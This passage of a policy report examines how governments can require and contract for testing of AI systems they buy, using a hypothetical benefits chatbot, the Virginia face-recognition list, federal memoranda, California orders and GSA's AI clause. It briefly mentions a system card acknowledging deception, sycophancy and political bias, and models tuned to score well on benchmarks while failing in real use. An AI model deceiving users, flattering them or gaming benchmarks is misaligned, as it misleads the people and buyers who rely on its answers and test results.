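When state officials applied the law, they set a higher standard than it required. The Virginia Department of General Services' *Approved Facial Recognition Algorithms* (2025) lists only algorithms that reached 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one tests or at least three in its one-to-many tests. One-to-one software decides whether two photographs show the same person, such as a traveller and her passport photo. One-to-many software searches a whole database for a match, which is what police need to identify an unknown suspect from a picture. An algorithm that qualified only through its one-to-one scores would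 therefore fail the check on use.

The one-to-many scores also left out searches for people who aren't in the database. The department used NIST's results for searches with no minimum match quality, where a search succeeds if the right person comes first in the list of candidates. These scores measure how often the software finds a person who is in the database. Software in this mode always returns a candidate, so when the person isn't in the database, the top candidate is always wrong, even if the software scored 98%.

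The department handled versions better. Its list included exact releases, such as cogent-007 and cogent-008, and police had to confirm with the vendor that they were using the release that had met the threshold, although this check still relied on the vendor's word. The department also warned that fair results depended on trained examiners and sound investigative practice as well as the algorithm.

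The law expired on July 1, 2026. The text now in force bars campus police from buying or using face recognition unless another statute expressly allows it.

A benefits agency couldn't copy the Virginia approach in full, even with better drafting. Matching faces is much the same task in every police department, so one national test can serve them all. But the right answer to a claimant's question depends on her state's manual, which no national test is likely to cover. A public score could still help an agency judge how well a model handles tasks common to all states, such as working out dates or admitting uncertainty.

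### Audits of the developer

Several newer schemes examine the company that trained the model. One is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act. It calls on developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. If the benefits agency could obtain the evaluators' findings, it might learn how well the base model resists misuse, but the findings would not cover income limits.

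In Illinois, SB 315 became law in July 2026 and requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An agency buying a chatbot in December 2026 can't ask for one of these audits because the duty hasn't started. Even in 2028, the law will apply to the developer but presumably not to an integrator that trains no frontier models of its own.

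A 2026 Virginia law requires a legislative commission to study whether the emerging frameworks for "independent verification organizations" in AI are credible, and to report by November 1, according to Williams Mullen's *General Assembly Hot Topic Bills*. The study is about preventing personal injury and property damage. A claimant who loses her benefits because of a wrong answer may suffer neither, so even a credible verifier of this kind might not check for the harm that matters most to the agency.

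Anyone relying on an audit also needs to know how deep it went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, and more than 30 other researchers published it alongside the launch of AVERI, his non-profit institute for independent AI audits. By frontier AI auditing, they mean that outsiders rigorously check whether what developers say about safety and security is true, and judge how well the developers' systems and working methods meet the standards that apply to them. Auditors would need secure access to non-public information.

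AAL-1 is a time-limited audit of a system. It roughly matches current practice, with restricted access and limited outside testing, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. At AAL-4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors. The Decoder quotes a description of this level as "treaty-grade", which suggests evidence that rival governments could accept from each other. Brundage and his co-authors propose AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal.

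The scale would help a purchasing officer with the checks on method and detail, since a higher level means the auditors saw more and took less on trust. It wouldn't help with the checks on version, configuration or use. But a small agency could never test a model's underlying safeguards as thoroughly as a team with deep access inside the developer, so a high-level audit would add valuable evidence to a test of the finished chatbot. A European buyer that wanted such an audit would have to state what AAL-2 requires as well as naming it, because of the coffee case.

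### Government tests that buyers can't read

The US government has begun testing some of the most capable models before release, and a vendor may well mention these tests in its bid. The main source of the tests is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directs federal agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises compulsory licensing.

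CAISI has its own voluntary testing agreements with developers, which also concern national security. Earlier agreements between NIST and two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Congressional Research Service also notes that, under the new order, major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find every risk. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that even developers may not know in advance whether their models meet the threshold, because the criteria are classified.

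Suppose the integrator tells the benefits agency that "the federal government has tested our model". Without proof, this is only the vendor's attestation. The claim's main strength may be that the tester was independent. But the developer may have changed the model between the test and the model's release. The government also asked about cyberattacks and didn't test the integrator's instructions. The agency has no way to check the test's method, sample or detail.

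Even if the agency trusted the NSA completely, a more basic problem is that the order's threshold measures how capable a model is. A model can qualify as "covered" because it is good at hacking, or fall below the threshold because it is bad at it, and neither result shows that the model is safe. A vendor that advertised its model as a covered frontier model would only be telling the agency that the model is powerful.

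People rely on test results they haven't read. A diner trusts a restaurant's hygiene rating without seeing the inspector's notes, because she knows roughly what the inspector checked, what the rating means and which kitchen it covers. A buyer could similarly rely on a secret AI test if it knew the question, the pass mark, the exact product and the outcome, and if someone with no stake in the sale had read the rest. Classified benchmarks largely hide the question and the pass mark.

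The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" but doesn't mention sharing them with public buyers. It also directs officials to help state and local authorities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A state could therefore receive a covered model without seeing the assessment of it.

A short unclassified statement would close some of this gap if the government tester, not the vendor, signed it. It could give the model version, the date, the general question and whether the model met a stated standard. Commercially confidential reports are easier to handle because the agency can read them under a non-disclosure agreement.

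The benefits agency can do without the classified results because its main worries are wrong answers and unsafe promises. A state buying an AI agent to run its computer network would have more reason to seek them, perhaps by asking whether an official with a security clearance could read the assessment.

### Three bids for the benefits chatbot

Suppose three integrators, Alder, Birch and Cedar, bid for the contract, and each says its evidence makes further testing unnecessary. Before opening the bids, the agency decided it wanted 3,000 ordinary conversations without a serious failure, which would put an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. It also wanted 300 conversations with people in danger, again without a serious failure.

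Alder submits the developer's system card for its base model, which was published last month and covers the exact version Alder uses. Birch submits an independent firm's report on the version of its chatbot piloted last year in one of the state's counties. The firm ran both kinds of conversation, in the numbers the agency wants, and found no serious failures. Birch has since moved to a newer model and rewritten the chatbot's instructions. Cedar submits an independent report from last month on the chatbot it is offering, with 3,000 clean conversations drawn at random from real enquiries.

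| Check | Alder's system card | Birch's report from last year | Cedar's current report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Configuration | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Use | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Method and sample | Fails | Passes | Fails for people in danger |
| Independence | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Date | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Detail | Fails | Passes | Passes |

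Alder's card might contain thousands of test results, but none comes from a conversation about this state's benefits, and the card gives scores without transcripts. Some system cards include sections on work by outside evaluators, which would make the evidence more independent if those evaluators controlled what the developer published. They still wouldn't have tested Alder's chatbot. The agency would have to test it from scratch and spend 110 hours marking 3,300 conversations.

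The agency can't use the old results. Birch's new model may be better on average, as Birch will probably argue, but it could still get wrong what the old one got right, and the new instructions add further uncertainty. The agency can reuse the test, though. The firm already has questions and marking rules that worked, so it could use them on the current chatbot. It should write new versions of any questions that Birch has seen. The marking would take as long as it did for Alder.

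Cedar's report comes closest to meeting the testing condition. People hiding from someone violent account for about one conversation in 2,000, so Cedar's 3,000 random conversations would include only one or two on average. The agency needs to add its 300 conversations with people in danger, which take ten hours to mark, and should probably spend another seven hours on the spot check. Cedar's bid would then meet the condition with about 17 hours of marking.

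The agency's savings could be smaller than these figures. If Alder and Birch both agree to full tests, the agency might put the same new questions to Cedar's chatbot too, to compare all three directly. Cedar's report will also be good evidence only while the chatbot stays unchanged, so the contract needs to require Cedar to give notice of changes.

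## How governments can impose the requirement

The agency that compared Alder, Birch and Cedar wrote its own testing condition and set its own pass mark. A nearby health department may buy a similar chatbot without asking for any test. A governor, budget office or legislature that wants every agency to be equally careful has to make a general rule, which can take several forms.

### Six kinds of rule

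| Rule | Whom it binds | Easiest way to avoid a test | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra points in scoring | Nobody, since a bidder can give up the points | Bid a lower price | Staff who can rate test evidence |
| Attestation | Vendors that want a contract | Sign a vague statement | Clerks, and investigators if a statement looks false |
| Documentation duty | Vendors that want a contract | Send the developer's system card | Staff who understand technical documents |
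| Pass-or-fail entry condition | Every bidder in a tender that includes it | Sell to the agency without a tender | Testers, or staff who can judge a test report |
| Central pre-approved list | Vendors that want to be on it, and agencies that must buy from it | Change the product after approval | A central team that can test and retest |
| Statute | Everyone within its definitions, including companies that sell nothing to the government | Fall outside the definitions | A regulator with the staff to check and the power to punish |

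Extra points have the least effect because a bidder can make up for losing them on other criteria. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes a city where evaluators mark each bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan. Suppose the benefits agency gives up to 40 points for price and 5 for allowing tests. The cheapest bidder gets all 40 price points, and a bidder charging twice as much gets 20. If a bidder that allows tests charges $1 million, an otherwise equal bidder that refuses them wins by charging less than $875,000. Still, points may be the best choice in a market where hardly any bidders offer test evidence yet, because an entry condition could leave the agency with no bids.

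An attestation costs vendors little, so a government can require one from thousands of companies at once. If a vendor turns out to have lied, the government has the signed statement as evidence. But a company can truthfully attest that it has a policy against discriminatory answers without ever having tested its chatbot in Spanish.

Requiring vendors to provide documentation gives an agency more information, but the agency still has to interpret it. Vendors often left performance results out of the GovAI Coalition's voluntary fact sheets. If documentation were compulsory, the agency could at least reject blank answers. It might still struggle to judge the answers it received. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asks vendors for a measure of accuracy but doesn't know whether the figures it receives are good.

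A testing condition usually takes the form of an entry condition. A single agency can write one into its next tender without waiting for the rest of the government, but it offers no protection outside that tender.

A central list lets one skilled team do work that fifty agencies would otherwise repeat or skip. That team could check how well the benefits chatbot resists manipulation, but an agency that wanted to copy Virginia's list would still have to test the answers that depend on its own manual.

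A statute's main advantage is that it can bind the developer, with whom the benefits agency has no contract. But statutes are slow to pass and change, and New York's hiring law shows how little one can achieve if employers decide for themselves whether it applies. A legislature can also use a statute to make agencies adopt one of the other rules, as Washington State did when it told agencies to require testing interfaces from their facial recognition providers.

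### The federal memoranda

The Office of Management and Budget has issued three memoranda on buying AI since September 2024: M-24-18, M-25-22 and M-26-04. The first two contain testing requirements, while the third mostly requires documents.

*Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Young, 2024), issued by President Biden's budget director, set the original rules. They were strictest for AI that could affect people's rights or safety. Contracts for such systems had to give the agency enough access and time to test them in a real-world context. This included "testing carried out by others on behalf of" the agency, so an agency without specialists could use a university or a testing firm. Alternatively, the agency could accept regular results from the vendor's own real-world tests, which had to be reproducible where practicable.

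An agency running its own evaluation had to use data it had defined itself and, as far as practicable, keep that data from the vendor. Contracts could not stop agencies from publishing their test methods and results. Where appropriate, agencies also had to obtain test results on discrimination, and could accept a third party's assessment if it was equally detailed. This last provision resembles the idea of equivalent evidence, but it covered only discrimination.

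The 2024 memorandum also applied to existing contracts. Agencies had until November 1, 2024 to identify contracts for risky AI and until December 1 to make them comply. An agency that could not put the required safeguards in place had to stop using the system unless it had a waiver. For other AI, the rules applied to tenders issued from March 23, 2025. Eleven days later, the Office of Management and Budget, now under President Trump, rescinded the memorandum and replaced it.

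The April 2025 replacement kept most of these testing terms, including both ways of meeting them and the rule about hidden test data. Because two administrations that disagreed on much of AI policy chose nearly the same terms, a state could copy them without seeming to take a side.

The larger change is that the April memorandum sets no deadline for agencies to fix existing contracts, and applies to tenders issued from September 30, 2025, and to extensions of older contracts from around the same date. As worded, neither text covers tenders issued between April 3 and September 29, 2025.

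A companion memorandum on using AI, M-25-21, adds duties that don't depend on the contract. For "high-impact" AI, agencies must test before deployment, assess the likely effects and stop using systems that don't comply, according to Federal Budget IQ's *White House Shifts AI Policy Direction*. A federal agency that signed a contract without testing rights could therefore pay for a system it isn't allowed to use.

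Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, issued the third memorandum in December 2025. It carries out an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which wants language models to be truthful and politically neutral. In every tender for a language model, agencies must ask for:

- the acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may and may not do with the model;
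- a model, system or data card;
- tutorials or guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles.

None of these has to contain a test result. The memorandum says cards often include benchmark scores, but it doesn't name a benchmark or require a score.

Agencies may ask for more if their planned use calls for it, as Vought suggests it could for systems the public will use. At this enhanced level, an agency can request the results and methods of the vendor's bias tests, and benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty. It can also ask how training affected factual accuracy, what the filters block, whether the vendor uses red-teaming, and what an integrator has added to someone else's model. These answers could tell a federal official a good deal about the benefits chatbot, but they would all come from the company selling it.

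In this memorandum, Vought also advises federal agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights or other "sensitive technical data". He doesn't discourage them from testing a model through an interface.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum expires on December 11, 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise, so a three-year contract signed this month would outlast it by two years. Terms already in the contract would presumably still bind the vendor, but agencies might stop including them in new contracts.

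### Self-testing and the case for a light rule

In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, policy researcher Merve Hickok (2026) objects that the December memorandum lets vendors evaluate themselves. Companies can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks, many of which the industry designed, while the model still fails in real use. She contrasts the December memorandum with the April one, which requires independent evaluation.

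She uses xAI's Grok as an example of how much system cards vary. xAI first released Grok 4 without a card. In a later card, it acknowledged deception, sycophancy and political bias but gave no meaningful detail on what it had done about them, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". Since the memorandum doesn't specify what a card must cover, an agency could accept either card and still comply with the rule.

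The formal gap is narrower than this contrast suggests. Vought describes the December memorandum as complementing the April one, so the earlier testing terms still apply to language models. The greater danger is that, in practice, a busy official could collect the four documents and think nothing more was required.

Hickok's criticism of how the rules treat existing contracts is harder to answer. Vought asks agencies to modify these contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before extending them. Most of the leading developers already had federal contracts when he issued this instruction. In September 2025, xAI signed an 18-month contract to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. The contract predates the April memorandum's start date and runs until about March 2027, so that memorandum would apply to it only if it were extended. Hickok also notes that the government has added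 no guardrails to the models on USAi, the shared federal platform. A purchasing officer should therefore not assume that a model on the platform has been approved for her purpose.

Supporters of a light rule worry more about agencies failing to adopt useful tools. When the White House (2025) announced the April policies, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer said that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Delay does have drawbacks. If testing held up the benefits chatbot for two months, claimants would miss 400,000 conversations with it, and some of them would wait on a busy phone line instead.

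A strict rule could also exclude small vendors. Vought points out that agencies often buy models through resellers and integrators, who can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. Excluding these companies could leave an agency to choose among a few large developers, which would conflict with the April memorandum's aim of having agencies seek out new entrants.

Hickok replies that the extra work is worth it because AI can wrongly end someone's benefits or contribute to a wrongful arrest. She has interviewed more than 20 public procurement professionals and reports that all of them wanted independent evaluations. People who agree to such interviews may care about AI procurement more than most, so the interviews don't measure opinion across the profession, but they do suggest that some of the people who would have to do the extra work would welcome it.

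Barbaccia complains about procurement in general and doesn't single out testing. A government could respond by cutting paperwork for a tool that summarises staff meetings, while still requiring tests for one that tells people whether they qualify for food benefits.

### California's attestation order

In State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026), signed on March 30, Governor Gavin Newsom told the state's purchasing and technology departments to recommend new "certifications" within 120 days. These would allow companies that want state business to "attest to and explain" their own policies and safeguards, rather than have an outside examiner assess them.

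The order lists harmful bias, violations of civil rights and liberties, and illegal content such as child sexual abuse material. If the benefits chatbot gave every claimant the same wrong income limit, the error might not fall under any of these headings. The list isn't exhaustive, so the departments could have added accuracy.

The Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* describes a process that would vet companies partly on how they attest to and explain their safeguards. The duty to explain makes this more than a formality, because an official who read an explanation closely could ask difficult questions. But nothing in the order requires anyone to run the product.

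Commentators differed on how much California's executive order would do. Daniel Kim, in *California's AI Executive Order Is a Good Start*, saw the state moving from designing policy to carrying it out. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called the order "legally modest in its ambition" because it asks only for recommendations that the state may adopt. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* added that it doesn't direct agencies to re-evaluate existing contracts.

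The recommendations were due on July 28, 2026. The departments do not appear to have published them, and the state does not appear to have adopted any certification. The departments may have reported in private, because the order required them to submit their recommendations to the governor but not to publish them. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, refers to the March order but does not mention any result.

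Newsom had signed two laws earlier in September, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The September executive order gives a state agency until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria that verification organisations must meet.

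These laws deal mainly with who is fit to conduct tests, but a duty to undergo testing may come later. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out recommendations, published on November 18, that the state write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent safety testing during training, development and deployment. If these became law, a developer could no longer avoid testing by declining to sell to the state. The proposals mainly address catastrophic risks, so the benefits agency would still need its own test of the chatbot's answers.

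The September laws could help public buyers sooner. Once California certifies some verification organisations, an agency could name them in a tender as examples of testers it accepts as independent.

### AI that arrives without a tender

All the purchasing rules share a weakness, because a great deal of AI enters government without a competitive purchase. Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees, most of them in technology departments, in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They conclude that cities usually acquire AI without a formal tender.

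Cities acquire some AI tools through purchasing cards, which let employees buy things below a certain price at their own discretion. Many AI subscriptions fall below that price. Other tools are free, or are gifts from companies, foundations or universities. Palantir, for example, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". Cities also make cooperative purchases, or "piggyback" on existing contracts, often without renegotiating the terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, sometimes without letting the city opt out.

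The finding rests on what employees said, not on a count of purchases. The researchers recruited cities through personal contacts, and most were large. "Usually" is therefore an informed impression. The employees' job is to keep track of purchases, but some admitted that they couldn't. An IT director said his department could see little or nothing of what others bought below the price limit. One employee had used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information.

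Issuing a tender did not guarantee that a city could test a system before buying it, either. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use systthat vendors kept behind a paywall, and several employees regretted terms they had agreed to before problems appeared. In one recent chatbot purchase, the risk of wrong answers was "not part of the conversation" with the vendor. An agency that wants to test a system before signing therefore has to require access in the tender.

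Three of the cities responded by setting up an AI review separate from the tendering process. An employee who wanted an AI tool, even a free one, had to ask specialists in the IT department to assess it first. The review worked best where reviewers could block a purchase. In one city with a compulsory review, a vendor told the IT director that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary, and she refused the purchase. In other cities the reviewers could only advise, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had not met the city's standards.

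The six kinds of rule differ a good deal in how well they cope with these routes:

- Extra points and entry conditions work only where there is a tender. A card purchase has no scoring and no rival bids.
- A government could require an attestation or documents from any vendor it pays, including one paid by card. It would be harder to get them from the maker of a free website that an employee uses without telling anyone. A piggyback contract would include them only if the first government had asked.
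- A central list can cover cards, gifts and free tools, provided that the rule forbids employees to use anything not on it. Employees in the study wanted something like this, since they hoped that a third party would vet systems for them.
- A statute reaches a free tool if it binds the developer or governs the agency's use. A statute about "procured" AI would have the same gap as a purchasing rule.

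The safest approach is to apply the requirement whenever an agency uses AI, not only when it buys it. Federal agencies have to test high-impact AI before they deploy it, however they acquired it. The December memorandum, by contrast, applies to models that agencies procure, but not to those they get under a free open-source licence. Vought tells agencies to set up their own checks before using those models.

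If the state followed the federal approach, the benefits agency would have to test a chatbot even if it received it as a gift. A rule about use binds only the agency and gives it no right to the vendor's instructions or logs, so the agency could still use a tender to make the vendor cooperate.

### Deciding which systems to cover

No government can test every spelling checker, so each of these rules needs limits on which systems it covers. Whether anyone tests a benefits chatbot can depend as much on those limits as on the choice of rule.

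**Risk tiers.** The April 2025 memorandum tells agencies to decide early whether a system is likely to have high-impact uses, meaning those where the AI's output is the "primary basis for decisions or actions" that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, safety or access to important government services. This could leave the same gap as Canada's directive, because an integrator might argue that officials decide the claims and its chatbot only answers questions. A state could close the gap the same way, by naming systems that advise the public.

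The tier should also depend on how the agency uses the system, rather than on which product it buys. An agency might buy a chatbot to give out office hours and a year later let it answer questions about eligibility. The 2024 memorandum dealt with this by requiring agencies to update the contract when they moved a system to a use that affected rights or safety.

**Thresholds.** Most purchasing rules apply only above a certain price. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that cities use price to identify the riskiest projects. This may work for road repairs, but one city in the study ran a generative AI pilot for $5, and no plausible price threshold would cover a contract at $0.42 per agency. The number of people affected is a better measure. A state could require a test for any system that handles more than 1,000 conversations a month with the public, whatever its price. Below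 that level, a fault in one conversation in 1,000 would affect at most about one person a month. The state could also require tests for dangerous uses, regardless of size.

**Ordinary software and contractors' tools.** Both the 2024 and the April 2025 memoranda exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors, unless people use them mainly for the AI. This keeps the rule manageable but exempts some of the added features that city employees complained about. The memoranda also exclude AI that a contractor uses on its own initiative. If the benefits agency hired a call-centre company whose staff pasted claimants' questions into a chatbot, claimants could get the same wrong answers, and the rule would not require anyone to test the chatbot. The April memorandum tells agencies to consider making vendors disclose such use, which seems the minimum an agency should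 require of a call centre.

**Waivers.** Sometimes an agency needs a system before anyone can test it, for instance after a flood. If the rule allowed no exceptions, officials would probably ignore it or describe the product as something other than AI. Federal agencies that grant waivers for high-impact systems must track them, report them to the budget office and disclose them publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Publishing waivers also helps with a problem investigators met in New York, where nobody could tell whether a missing audit broke the law. If a government publishes its waivers and a list of the systems its rule covers, a listed system with neither a test report nor a waiver is in breach.

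**National security.** All three memoranda exempt national security systems, and the first two also exempt the intelligence agencies. Vought encourages agencies to apply the December rules to national security systems where practicable. The exemption depends on the system, so a military department that buys a chatbot for ordinary office work would probably still have to follow the rules. A state that wants a similar exemption should define it just as narrowly. Exempting whole departments for "public safety" would free the police from having to test face recognition, where a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

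**Existing contracts.** A testing term is easiest to add at renewal, when the vendor wants the agency to extend the contract. The April 2025 memorandum relies on this approach, but renewal may be years away. The 2024 memorandum set a fixed date for risky systems but gave agencies less than ten weeks, which is very little time to renegotiate with a vendor that has no duty to agree. A state could combine the two approaches by adding the term to most contracts at renewal and giving agencies a year to test every system that advises people on benefits, health or safety. If a vendor refused, the agency could still test the chatbot through its public interface and switch it off if the answers were bad, though it might have to keep paying until the contract ended.

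## Contract terms for testing, changes and failure

A purchasing rule binds the integrator only through a signed contract. If the contract's terms are loose, the integrator can comply fully and still leave the agency unable to test the chatbot properly or stop paying for it.

Standard purchasing terms don't help much. The usual US federal contract for commercial goods and services lets the government test what the vendor has "tendered for acceptance", meaning handed over for approval, according to the copy published by SamSearch (2026). After acceptance, the government keeps only limited rights, which it must use promptly and before the item materially changes, unless a defect caused the change. These terms suit goods that stay the same after delivery, such as desks, but a chatbot may change every few weeks. After a model update, an integrator could argue that the product the agency wants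 to reject no longer exists.

### Three versions of a federal clause

GSA, the federal purchasing agency, published the first draft of its AI clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March and a heavily revised draft in June. According to the law blog Inside Government Contracts, GSA announced the final version on September 28, and the clause took effect on October 19.

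The final version is a class deviation, which is a clause or practice that departs from federal procurement rules for a whole group of contracts instead of a single one. Those rules include the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which federal agencies share, and GSA's own supplement to it. GSA can use a class deviation to put new terms into contracts before it completes formal rulemaking, which includes a period for public comment. Koses (2026) explains in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* that a class deviation lasts until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. A vendor that signs a contract containing the clause is bound by it, but GSA could drop the clause from future contracts fairly quickly.

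Contracting officers, who sign for the government, may also add the clause to existing contracts "with appropriate consideration", meaning that the vendor must get something in return. GSA doesn't plan to publish a line-by-line comparison of old and new rules, and Koses suggests using AI tools to find the differences.

The main changes that affect testing are these:

| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since October |
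|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI of any kind | Large language models that process government data | AI the government buys, if a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Government's own tests | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Still without advance notice | Its own automated benchmarks, on the system as deployed |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | At any time |
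| Vendor's share of the cost of removing the system | Reasonable costs, with no cap | Capped at a percentage the contracting officer sets | Capped at 25% of the affected order |
| Other companies bound | Vendor answers for any company whose AI it uses | Companies in listed roles, such as developer or operator | Subcontractors that handle government data |

The October clause lists chatbots as covered products, so it would apply to a federal version of the benefits chatbot but normally not to a state agency's. However, the March draft defined "Government" to include any body entitled to buy through GSA, and states can buy some technology that way.

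### Being able to run the test

Without a right to test, an agency depends on the integrator's willingness to cooperate, which may end after the first bad result. The October clause keeps this right. It lets the government assess a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses (quoted in Will 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government can also test the system as configured for its users, so a vendor can't offer the developer's unconfigured model instead.

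The wording covers "automated assessments", which don't include a welfare lawyer typing questions as if she were a claimant. This might not matter in practice, because government staff may use the system by hand anyway, but a state drafter could avoid the argument by writing "by hand or automatically".

The March version required the vendor to provide tools and interfaces with which the government could run its benchmarks automatically. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) reports that the October version requires only "best efforts" to provide them. A vendor that tried hard and failed would still comply, and an agency with a full right to test could have to do so through a chat window that locks after fifty messages. This is the largest loss between the first version and the last. A state could restore the March requirement and add a minimum testing capacity, such as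 3,000 conversations within two days.

The clause directs the tests at the production system, the one people use. Zava, who writes about technology operations, agrees and would try the testing route during a pilot, because a demonstration on a separate connection wouldn't show how the real service behaves. But live tests could slow the chatbot for claimants, and if it had gained the ability to file appeals, a test might file a real one. A separate test copy avoids both problems, though the integrator then knows that every message to it is a test. An agency should ask for access to both systems, run its large tests on the copy, and send some of the same questions to the live chatbot to check that the answers match.

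The 2024 White House memorandum on buying AI expressly allowed outside testers to test on an agency's behalf. GSA's March draft gave the right to assess the system to "the Government", but a separate paragraph let authorised government contractors use the system, and a testing firm hired by an agency could probably have relied on that. Zava and Will both describe the October right as the government's own, and neither mentions outside testers.

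A federal agency could fairly argue that a firm it hires is acting as the government, since agencies do much of their work through contractors. But a vendor could object that the firm also works for the vendor's competitors, and the dispute might take months. The agency should settle the point in writing when it places its order.

**Terms of service.** A tester who clicks "I agree" when logging in may be agreeing not to try to bypass the safeguards. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the October clause overrides any terms that conflict with it, including those users accept just by clicking or browsing. But the developer's automated checks can still suspend the account, so the developer has to exempt the testers' accounts from those checks before the test starts.

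Test questions pass through the vendor's computers, so the vendor could save them and train the next version on the answers. The March draft addressed this by defining the government's benchmarks, test data and methods as government data. Its ban on training models with government data therefore covered the test questions. So did its rule limiting when the vendor's staff could read such data and requiring a log each time they did. A state can copy this definition, but should check whether its public-records law would let a competitor, or the integrator itself, request the questions.

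An integrator that fears a leak will hand over as little as it can. The March draft required the government to keep the vendor's confidential documents secret unless a specific legal requirement forced it to disclose them. The June draft went further and exempted trade secrets from the duty to provide documentation, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The March approach is better for testing because the June exemption would let an integrator call its instructions a trade secret, leaving the tester unable to find out why an answer was wrong.

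### Notice of changes and access to the next version

GSA's clause requires the vendor to report certain changes within seven calendar days. This duty hardly changed between March and October. It covers any change that materially increases bias, weakens the safeguards or limits on the model's behaviour, or makes the answers less truthful or worse in other ways. The notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the vendor evaluated it and any harm the vendor found.

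The seven days start when the vendor identifies the problem, and nothing stops the vendor from making the change first. The benefits chatbot handles about 47,000 conversations a week, so many claimants could get worse answers before the agency finds out. A vendor that doesn't test its changes may never identify a problem, in which case the seven-day period would never start.

The seven-day rule also doesn't suit a buyer that relies on test results, because it requires a report only when the vendor finds harm. The agency needs to know about any material change, meaning one large enough to make those results unreliable, whether or not the vendor thinks the chatbot got worse. If an integrator such as Birch moved to a newer model with better benchmark scores, it would find no harm and have nothing to report.

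The March draft had a better rule for some of these cases. It required the vendor to give 30 days' notice before adding a new AI supplier or materially changing an existing one, so an integrator planning to use another company's model to save money would have had to tell the agency first.

Agencies can also look for changes themselves. Some systems send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, a practice called routing. For agentic systems, the October clause requires vendors to make available a summary of routing decisions, the sources the system consulted and the steps it took, as far as the system records them. A benefits agency could require the same summary for its chatbot and use it to notice if a model it had never tested started answering questions about household income. According to the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's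 internal reasoning".

Before replacing a model, the vendor must make reasonable efforts to give the government access to both the old and the new one. The minimum period is 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The March draft didn't define "major" or "minor", so a vendor that wants the shorter period has a reason to call its new version minor. Marking the 3,300 conversations in the agency's full test takes 110 hours, or nearly 14 working days for one person, but a 15-day window contains at most 11 working days. The agency would need a second marker, or a term that bases the window on whether the underlying model has changed, regardless of the vendor's label.

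Zava recommends that private companies copy this part of the clause, but warns that an evaluation window is of little use to a buyer without its own test suite. An agency that waits for the notice before writing its test questions will probably spend most of the 30 days writing them.

An integrator can't promise 30 days if the developer gives it less, so the October clause has a weaker rule for models that a third party controls. The vendor must pass on the developer's retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it is available. This is realistic, but the agency gets only as much time as the developer allows.

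### What happens after a bad result

GSA's clause gives the government a right to test but sets no pass mark. Since October, the vendor has had to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model answer factual questions accurately and admit uncertainty. If a federal benefits chatbot gave the wrong income limit in 3% of test conversations, the vendor could reply, perhaps correctly, that it had made reasonable efforts. The result would be useful evidence of a breach but wouldn't prove one. A contract that promised a maximum number of serious failures in a defined test would leave much less room for dispute.

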